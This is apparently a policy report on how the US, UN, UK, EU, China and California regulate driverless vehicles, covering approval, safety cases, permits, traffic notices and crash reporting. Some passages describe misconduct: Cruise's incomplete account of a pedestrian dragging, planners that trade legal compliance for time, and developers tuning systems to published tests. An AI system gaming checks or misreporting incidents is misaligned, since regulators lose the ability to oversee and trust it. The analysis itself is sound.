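The federal standards obstruct vehicles designed to operate without a human driver, because some of them assume a driver who presses a brake pedal and checks mirrors. The maker of such a vehicle can ask NHTSA for an exemption. An ordinary exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles per maker in any 12 months, and the agency can attach conditions. Ahsan and colleagues consider exemptions too limited for large commercial fleets.

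Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox self-certified the vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA then investigated whether the certification was sound. In August 2025 the agency closed the inquiry and granted an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox received a further federal clearance in July 2026. Tesla also plans to deploy its Cybercab without conventional controls, and NHTSA opened an investigation of that vehicle in September 2026.

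An exemption is the nearest thing in US federal law to approval before use, because the agency can refuse it or demand information in return. But the agency has this opportunity only because the vehicle lacks required equipment. A robotaxi with the same planner and a steering wheel needs no exemption, even if nobody uses the wheel.

### Federal proposals in 2026

NHTSA spent much of 2026 trying to remove equipment rules that assume a human driver. In January it asked the public which requirements no longer served safety and held back new technology. In March, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on the gear selection standard. In June the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while still requiring the same braking performance. That change would help the Cybercab, according to Claims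 Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It would also remove one of the reasons a manufacturer must go to the agency before deployment. The change has no legal effect until NHTSA issues a final rule.

The agency also wants to regulate how automated vehicles drive. Jonathan Morrison, its head, said in July that it would seek comment on "behavioral competencies" for them and on tests to measure those competencies. Morrison wants objective standards, so that a maker can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. These would be the first federal standards to address the choices described in the previous sections. In July, the agency had already proposed the brake-pedal change but still had to ask the public what these standards should contain.

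That month Morrison also called on companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of first responders, who, he said, are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". NHTSA planned meetings with developers. Companies have reason to take the demand seriously because NHTSA can order recalls, but the demand creates no new legal duty and sets no test for cars to pass.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders, work zones, remote assistance, safety cases and behavioural competencies. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of the agency's presentation, the comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended.

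Congress could move faster. In February, Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. In a 2025 survey cited by Ahsan and colleagues, more than 93% of chief executives in the field called a federal policy framework the most important step towards safe deployment. If Congress does not pass the SELF DRIVE Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

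### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments negotiate vehicle rules, adopted two instruments on automated driving. They have largely the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's type approvals. Despite the June vote, it is not yet binding on any country as of December 2026. United Nations (2026), a formal notice dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. It will be adopted and take effect on 30 January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Even then, it will not apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new framework would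 enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for the Regulation.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement from 1998, to which the United States and China belong. The regulation leaves out the approval procedure because it has to work for countries that certify vehicles in different ways. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written reasons if it cannot. The regulation does not bind American companies until US authorities act. Sidley thinks they will "almost certainly" not copy it into US regulations, though it may influence what regulators expect from a credible safety argument.

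### From application to road

Suppose a company seeks approval under Regulation 185 for a robotaxi that will drive in one city, on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night but not in snow.

The company needs a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding, judging and correcting risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors examine the system periodically. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should verify that the company's safety policy covers its principles, governance and evidence of commitment, among other things. A good audit would establish who may approve a software release and whether engineers can stop one, not just that the company has the right documents. One proposed edit to the guidance would shift attention towards documents by deleting a sentence about actively developing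 staff competence and focusing on the "existence and maintenance" of training plans.

The company then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The case starts from a description of the operating scope. For the imagined robotaxi, one claim might be that it behaves safely around stopped buses. That claim rests on narrower ones that each need evidence, for example that the car recognises a bus in rain, identifies when the law forbids passing and stays stopped for as long as the law requires. If the company omits the last claim, a reader may still find the argument convincing, even though it doesn't show that the car waits long enough.

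The case must meet broad requirements. The draft that Sidley quotes says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that, where a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The Regulation, as quoted in the British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026), requires an overall level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human ...". Draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They may use a model driver or a list of expected behaviours, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that "no single approach is presumed better".

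Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation lets the company vary a dangerous scene thousands of times, but the results are useful only if the simulator behaves like the real world, so the company must show that its tools are credible and state their limits. Draft guidance on coverage, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers the operating environment, behaviours tested, scenario types and compliance with the rules of the road, and treats none of these as sufficient alone. Under another proposal, a company whose ADS helps to cause a collision during testing would have to find the root cause and show that it has addressed the problem before approval.

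The authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the management system and assesses the safety case. It can also run confirmatory tests. The draft guidance lets assessors choose scenarios inside the operating scope, at its edge or beyond it, and run them virtually if the simulator is adequate. An assessor could check how the imagined robotaxi responds when snow begins to fall halfway through a trip. This freedom matters because only repeating the company's tests would mostly confirm its results.

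After approval, the company must monitor the fleet, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to authorities and update its safety case with what it learns. It must report critical events promptly and broader trends periodically. The vehicles must record safety data that investigators can retrieve. SAE International proposed guidance that treats a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. The company will usually hold most of the data for that analysis.

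In October the European Commission presented research on monitoring indicators that might give warning before anyone is injured. The research used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. These are good scores, but both indicators measure closeness to other vehicles. They may miss a robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus on an empty street while keeping well clear of everything around it.

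### What the UN text leaves open

The negotiators have not yet adopted their guidance document, which explains what evidence should satisfy the requirements. It may go to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the Regulation takes effect on schedule, authorities could receive applications for at least a month before they have agreed on how to interpret it.

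In September Britain circulated a list of requirements in the text that have no matching provision for assessing them, and of assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. The negotiators list remote assistance among the subjects the original text did not address, even though a remote agent's wrong answer preceded the illegal school bus pass in Austin in January 2026. A British paper from October suggests possible new rules for how an ADS should perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

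The drafts also take different approaches to emergency scenes. The ADS must have a strategy for responding to instructions from police and other officials, but under the draft guidance that strategy may include remote intervention or letting the official drive the car away. Morrison objected to much the same burden on American crews. A stricter proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would make the ADS itself always responsible for detecting and responding to ambulances and other priority vehicles.

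Mutual recognition makes the quality of each country's assessment more important. It saves a maker from proving the same thing in dozens of countries, but it also means that other countries may accept a vehicle on the basis of a weak assessment. A broad standard gives assessors more room to differ than a braking test does. At a January session, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that merely receive another country's approval. Britain replied that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Commission has since proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems.

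### Britain, the European Union and China

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require self-driving vehicles to have authorisation as well as type approval. To be authorised, a vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally". A planner that accepts small violations to save time would have difficulty meeting the legal requirement. Each authorised vehicle must also have an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, a legal body responsible for its compliance throughout its operational life, according to the UK Parliament's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*.

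The Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation proposed that the safety principles should require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered that standard too low and unambitious, given what automated vehicles can do. The department answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the UN text would delay deployment and its benefits. The consultation also gives some idea of whether Britain will judge particular behaviours or only overall statistics. Members of the public at government workshops described good driving more readily in terms of behaviour than statistics, and two government agencies have developed behavioural competencies for automated vehicles from the way examiners assess human drivers. The Act separately requires ministers to assess the fleet's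 performance every year.

The European Union already has binding procedures for type approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). The current consolidated version dates from March 2026. The regulation requires a safety management system, specifies parameters for traffic scenarios and sets criteria for judging the maker's safety concept and virtual tests, as its recitals on EUR-Lex explain. Makers must also report data from vehicles in use. EU law can adopt UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025), so Regulation 185 could become a second route to the EU market.

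China also requires approval before sale. Its industry ministry has approved automated cars through a pilot programme, starting with two Level 3 models in December 2025, each limited to specified roads. In January 2026 China's delegate told the UN working party that its corresponding national regulation was based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but had additional and more detailed provisions.

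### Arguments or pass marks

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the UN drafting group, described the new rules as relying more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. Strict tests can work in simple situations. UN Regulation 157, for example, gives a formula for when a lane-keeping car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in, and it works because a motorway cut-in has few variables. But a robotaxi also meets school buses, hand signals, hoses across the road and parades. Regulators who tried to write a formula for each would always be behind, and a developer could tune its planner to the published tests and neglect everything else. A safety case makes the company responsible for finding hazards, since it knows its system best and can revise the argument when something unexpected happens.

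The same feature worries critics. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison with a careful driver means little without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. In its 2024 survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. The meaning of "unreasonable risk" is also open to dispute. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) stresses that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to agree on what to expect of a vehicle.

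Much of this disagreement depends on who reviews the maker's safety argument. Under type approval, the maker must persuade an official who can refuse approval, so even a flexible standard can have force. Self-certification has no such official, so the maker would only have to persuade itself. Objective tests suit the American system better because NHTSA can buy a car and repeat them. If the United States adopted safety cases without independent review, makers would judge their own compliance with a vague standard. Consumer Reports suggests that NHTSA could evaluate the cases itself or require outside experts to do so.

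A regulator can also use both fixed tests and safety cases. Some failures, such as passing a stopped school bus, are now so familiar that a fixed test for them would be cheap and hard to dispute. A safety case could cover hazards that nobody has listed yet. China appears to be moving toward this combination by adding more detailed provisions to the UN draft. In the United States, NHTSA's planned standards could supply the fixed tests, but the agency plans to address safety cases only in voluntary guidance.

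### What an assessor can see

A safety case shows an assessor the reasoning and test results that the company chose to present, but the planner's trade-offs are harder to see. Suppose the invented car from earlier, which has a 51-point penalty for illegally passing a stopped vehicle, also has a penalty of one point for each second it waits. In a 30-second test, the car waits behind a stopped bus and passes the test. After 51 seconds, it drives around the bus. An assessor who knew the weights could predict this, but with a learned planner she would have to think of running a longer test.

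Japan raised the problem at the UN in October 2026, in a paper on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decision. According to the paper, it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find root causes after an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues, discuss possible special requirements and only then consider amendments. Regulation 185 will therefore probably take effect before its drafters have agreed how to examine end-to-end systems, which the industry is moving towards.

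Assessors can partly get around this by auditing the people who trained the network. A management system could require the company to record its training penalties and who set them, and to compare the car's behaviour before and after every change. In the earlier example, where a better prediction model made the car less willing to wait, the auditor would ask whether anyone had been responsible for checking the effect on compliance with traffic law. If nobody was, the auditor has found a weakness without examining the network. The audit depends on the auditor's persistence and the quality of the company's records. It also cannot detect a trade-off that the company never noticed, and the engineers in that example had not noticed theirs.

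### When the software changes

Type approval assumes that the vehicle on the road matches the one the authority examined. But an ADS may change many times a year, and retraining a learned planner can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. The regimes treat such changes differently.

| Regime | What must happen before an update reaches the fleet |
|---|---|
| United States | No federal approval. The maker decides, and remains exposed to investigation and recall. |
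| UN and EU type approval | The maker runs an audited update system under UN Regulation 156. If the update affects the approval, the authority must agree first. |
| Great Britain | Type approval rules apply, and the authorised entity must keep the vehicle compliant. The government has still to settle the details of authorisation. |
| China | Under a 2022 notice, the industry ministry must approve updates that add or change automated driving at Level 3 or above. |

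For type approval, the hard part is deciding which updates affect the approval. An update that permits the car to drive on motorways clearly does, unlike a change to the cabin display. A retrained prediction model is harder to classify because it may change how long the car waits behind a bus while leaving every stated function the same. UN negotiators have listed "system updates and thresholds" for later work.

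A low threshold would send nearly every retraining back to the authority. That would catch more unintended changes, but it would also delay repairs, and a fleet with a known fault would have to either keep driving with it or stop until officials finished their review. Under the American system, a company that finds its cars entering closed lanes can send out a correction within days, but nobody outside the company needs to check beforehand whether it works or has made something else worse. The European Commission's proposals, as GlobalAutoRegs lists them, would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

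In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit a company's "AI management system", which covers training data, model development, validation, control of changes and monitoring in operation. Companies with such a system could update their models without seeking approval again, and authorities would not need special tests for each AI product. This would suit learned planners, which change too often for a traditional approval. But the authority would be approving the company's way of checking new models, so nobody outside the company would check how a new model handles, for example, a stopped bus before it drove on public roads.

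## Operating permits, traffic citations and restrictions

States, not federal agencies, decide which American streets a robotaxi may use and at what hours. California has unusually detailed rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised in April 2026. A robotaxi company there needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its vehicles may drive on public roads and under what conditions. The Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether the company may sell rides. The Commission works from the DMV's decision. In one filing with the Commission, Waymo attached a map of the operating scope that the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025.

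### What a deployment permit requires

California DMV's regulations, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company to test its cars for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on the kinds of road it wants to serve. One person takes about four years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 50,000 miles a day, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The test can expose a system that is plainly not ready, but a rare failure may not appear in 50,000 miles.

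The company also submits a description of its safety case, its crash reports from the previous year, records of hard braking and stalled vehicles, and proof that it can pay damages. It signs these documents under penalty of perjury. The DMV may consult outside experts on the safety case. The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A California official can therefore refuse a robotaxi before it carries the public, a power no official has under federal law.

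One of the required certifications directly affects the planner. The company must certify that its ADS follows the state's traffic code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. This exception allows a car to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but not to roll through a stop sign to save time. Other cases are less clear. If a prediction model treats a waiting car as a hazard to the traffic behind it, the developer could argue that moving off illegally was safer.

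The company proposes its own operating scope. It names the roads, the hours and the conditions that its vehicles cannot handle, such as certain weather, and certifies that they cannot drive themselves outside that scope. It must also notify local authorities with a list of every public road it will use, but they have no vote.

A permit does not expire, but the company needs new approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, change its hours, add a vehicle model, drop a listed restriction or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. New driving software is not on that list, so a company could retrain its planner and keep the same permit as long as the cars stayed on the same streets at the same hours.

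### Narrowing or withdrawing a permit

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly paper reports that the DMV had acted against only two companies. It can now also reduce the number of vehicles in an area, narrow the operating scope, shorten operating hours or require a human in the car. The procedure depends on how urgent the danger is.

| | Ordinary action | Immediate action |
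|---|---|---|
| Typical findings | Unreasonable risk, misleading information, failure to answer the DMV's questions | Imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information, an open federal recall of the ADS |
| Takes effect | After 30 days' notice | At once |
| Deadline to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| While the company waits | The DMV must postpone the order if it has not decided in time | The order stays in force, and the hearing must follow within 21 days |

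The DMV's director, or an officer the director picks from the department's staff, hears the appeal. The recall ground applies only to recalled vehicles, but it could affect a whole fleet because a software recall often covers every vehicle in it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the DMV relied on the imminent-hazard ground when it banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

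A restriction has no fixed length. The company must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once the correction satisfies the agency. This gives the company a stronger reason to repair the software than a fine would, because it loses business every day until the DMV accepts the repair. It also means the DMV judges the repair largely from the company's own data.

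### The Cruise case

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, sell rides in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down and had no legal power to impose a milder measure, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

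On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side impact, and California's regulations require companies to explain how a failing car would move away from traffic. But a careful driver who had just hit someone would not have moved the car without knowing where the person was.

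Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. It also concluded that staff had not told the officials about the dragging.

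Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for three weeks after the crash. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger and the misrepresentation. According to KQED, the Commission also suspended the permission it had given Cruise.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had omitted that its car dragged a pedestrian. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. These penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024, citing its cost and growing competition, and the service never returned. The suspension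 of Cruise's California permit to drive without a human was probably not the only cause, but Cruise never regained that permit.

The DMV had the legal power to stop Cruise's cars on 3 October, but it didn't know that it had reason to. It can now demand sensor data, camera footage and software version numbers, and restrict a company that fails to answer, but it has to know what to ask for. California requires a data recorder that keeps at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum doesn't cover the dragging, which happened after the collision.

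Outside records may not help much. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, looked for records of a crash in which a cyclist hit the door of a Waymo and was thrown into a second Waymo. The city's injury database had an entry, but it didn't identify the kind of car or mention the second one. A DMV spokesperson told the site that the department "meets regularly" with companies to review incidents, but a meeting of that kind failed in October 2023.

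### A notice instead of a ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light, but they had nobody to cite. A sergeant explained in a Cheddar report that officers can leave a parking ticket on an empty car but can ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The police reported the U-turn to Waymo as a "glitch".

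California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to deal with traffic violations by driverless cars. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, wanted police to be able to ticket the cars. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* describes how legislators weakened the bill late in the process, so that police can only report a violation. The DMV's April 2026 rules implemented the law.

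Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice records the alleged violation, the time, the place, the licence plate and confirmation that the automated driving system was on. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a manufacturer's representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. If the officer did not stop the car, they send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.

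After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice of noncompliance it received. The police need not send a copy, and the California State Assembly paper found it unclear how they could check that the DMV had received the notice. However, the company has a strong reason to comply, because a late or missing notice can lead the DMV to restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

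A robotaxi company faces no set penalty for a traffic violation. A human driver who makes an illegal U-turn in California pays a fine and normally gets one point on their licence. They can lose the licence if they get four points in a year, six in two years or eight in three. When a robotaxi company receives a notice, the DMV reviews it, investigates if necessary and decides whether the company must do anything. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the department may restrict or suspend a permit if the company can't correct the problem or the violations continue. No rule sets the number of notices that would lead to a restriction or suspension.

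Licence points would be hard to apply to a fleet. If the limit is four points a year, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year reaches it with a one-point ticket every 3,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 1.9 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's average, would get more than 600 tickets a month before reaching an equivalent limit. If the limit stayed at four tickets for the whole fleet, hardly any fleet could operate. Groveman defends the notice because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour. A notice can also lead to a change in every car at once, which a ticket to a human driver cannot do. This is a good reason to aim at repair rather than punishment, but it would be more convincing if the company had a deadline for the repair.

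Waymo does pay parking tickets, and city data obtained by Gazetteer SF (2026) show that its cars received 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines totalled $957,008, or about $115 a ticket and roughly $2 a day for each car. Electrek (2026) reported that one address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577 tickets and another nearby for 369. The fines were evidently too small to keep the cars from stopping repeatedly in the same places, though there may be no legal space close by, and a human taxi driver might well do the same.

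### Cars that stop too much

Most traffic enforcement targets cars that move when they should have waited. A developer can avoid much of this enforcement by making a car stop whenever its software is uncertain, but other people then have to deal with the stopped car.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. That is reasonable for one car at one broken light, but hundreds of cars met dark signals at about the same time, and their requests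 arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. The company has since updated the software.

The new rules address some of this. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and their staff must be able to immobilise a car or have it moved. Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations" to the DMV every quarter, including how long each lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly paper.

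The definition of an immobilisation, however, covers only a car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives off by itself doesn't count. Many of the 1,593 stops in December could therefore have been missing from the new reports.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic "geofence", a boundary around an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, but a stalled car can't leave the area. Officials must also set up the connection beforehand, and the company has 30 business days to give them the information they need to do so. A city that first asked on 1 July might have waited until mid-August.

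Waymos caused traffic jams in San Francisco during the 4 July celebrations. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes technical trouble among several of them near the Golden Gate Bridge. One drove over an exploding firework, and its two passengers smelled smoke and got out at the next junction. The city holds fireworks every Fourth of July, so they were predictable, unlike the December power cut. The DMV can reduce a fleet's size in one area or shorten its hours, although its ordinary procedure requires 30 days' notice.

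Penalising every stop would be dangerous. A Cruise car dragged a woman because it was trying to clear the lane after a crash. Heavy fines for blocking traffic would give developers a reason to prioritise clearing the lane, and cars would then move more often when their surroundings were uncertain. Penalising slow recovery of stopped cars is safer, because a company can speed up recovery by hiring more remote assistants or sending fewer cars into crowded areas, without programming its cars to take more risks.

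### Local, state or federal control

San Francisco's transport officials had objected to these stops long before the power cut. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about cars that had blocked lanes for between a few minutes and several hours. The known cases clustered downtown, on bus and cycle routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe or fatal crashes occur. The Authority thought most cases went unreported because they happened late at night. The Commission approved the expansion that August.

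Cities argue that stalled robotaxis disrupt the work of their fire crews, bus drivers and police, who are also the first to know about them. San Francisco isn't the only city affected. DeGeurin recounts that as many as five Waymos blocked crews responding to a shooting in Austin. Yet a Californian city can't limit the number of robotaxis on its streets or, except in an emergency, keep them off a particular road.

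The companies object to a patchwork of rules because they operate across so many jurisdictions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) counted 11 US cities with driverless Waymos in July, and the service in Los Angeles County alone crosses dozens of municipal boundaries. If each municipality issued permits with its own hours and fleet limits, a legal trip could become illegal partway through, and the company would have to prove the same software safe to each municipality. Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026) reports that Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, welcomed a "clear, workable path" to deployment when California adopted its rules. A July 2025 bill in Congress, which Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025) mentions, would go further and override state laws on autonomous commercial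 vehicles.

This argument is strong against local permits but weak against local traffic rules. Robotaxis already have to obey each city's speed limits and turn bans, and California requires companies to update their software by the day a new ordinance takes effect. Banning pickups outside a fire station, or closing a waterfront to robotaxis during fireworks, would mostly require a map change. Judging a safety case, by contrast, takes specialists that few cities employ. The DMV could meet part of the cities' demand under its existing powers, since it can restrict a fleet in a single area and can require information from a company after a credible report from a local agency. But a city can't compel the DMV to do either.

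San Francisco Mayor Lurie came into office promoting Waymo's growth as good for the city. In July 2026, however, he backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin to restrict automated vehicles, especially around emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

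## Incident reports, defect investigations and recalls

California can bar a robotaxi company from its freeways, but the federal government is responsible for getting a fault corrected in every vehicle nationwide. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release, so it usually acts after someone reports a problem in a crash report, complaint, petition or news story. If the reports suggest a pattern, its Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation to gather incidents and question the company. The office can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a deeper technical study. NHTSA must open an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, although a company can declare a recall itself at any time.

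After a recall, the agency can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. Tesla recalled about two million cars to keep drivers attentive while they used Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, and the agency opened a query into that recall in April 2024.

### Which crashes companies must report

Companies report crashes under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 to a list of named manufacturers and operators. The list had 106 names in May 2026. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It covers crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A crash requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death.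 A car that touches nothing can still count as involved if its steering or braking allegedly made another vehicle hit something.

A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of learning of it. A crash is serious if someone is killed or taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys in any vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. An ADS crash also qualifies if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious ADS crashes go into a report due on the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

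The reporting period begins when the company hears of an allegation, even an unverified one in a lawsuit or a news story. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The reporting rules used to be stricter. The June 2025 version abolished a one-day deadline, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Under the older thresholds, companies also had to report driver assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed, according to a summary by the legal news service Mondaq. Some hypothetical examples show which events companies must report now.

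| Event | Federal report |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi clips a cyclist and scratches the bicycle | Within five days |
| A driver switches off driver assistance 10 seconds before a crash that sets off an airbag | Within five days |
| A robotaxi reverses into a bollard and does $400 of damage | Monthly |
| Another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $400 of damage | None |
| A car on driver assistance hits a parked car and needs a tow, with no injury or airbag | None |
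| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus as children cross, and hits nobody | None |

NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year, 5,425 involving ADS and 3,704 involving driver assistance (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). These totals can't be used to rank companies because the order does not collect mileage. NHTSA also cautions on its data page that several companies may report the same crash.

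### Illegal driving without a crash

As the school bus example shows, the order does not capture illegal manoeuvres that don't end in a collision. This is its largest gap for anyone concerned with how a planner weighs risks, because a planner with a bad trade-off can repeat the same illegal manoeuvre many times before it hits anyone. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended in a collision, a fleet would on average make 999 of them before the first report. The data also omit speeding in a school zone and running a red light at an empty junction when no collision follows.

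Several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA to widen the order in the spring of 2026. The agency refused in May. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and argued that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies, and that requiring mileage figures would change the programme's purpose. It relies on complaints and the news to learn about events the order doesn't cover. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for these changes.

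The argument that reporting is too burdensome is not very persuasive for well-defined violations. NHTSA estimates that some 110 companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, about the work of ten full-time employees. Reporting every illegal pass of a school bus would add little to that. Reporting all near misses would be harder, because someone would have to define them and a large fleet could produce thousands. Companies also can't report violations they don't notice, and a car that fails to recognise a bus may not record that it passed one.

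Members of the public can fill some of the gap by filing defect petitions, such as the one alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the allegation concerns 1,000 vehicles and records no crashes. The agency must now decide whether to grant the petition and investigate. A petition does not require a collision, but it depends on a bystander who has a camera and knows that petitions exist.

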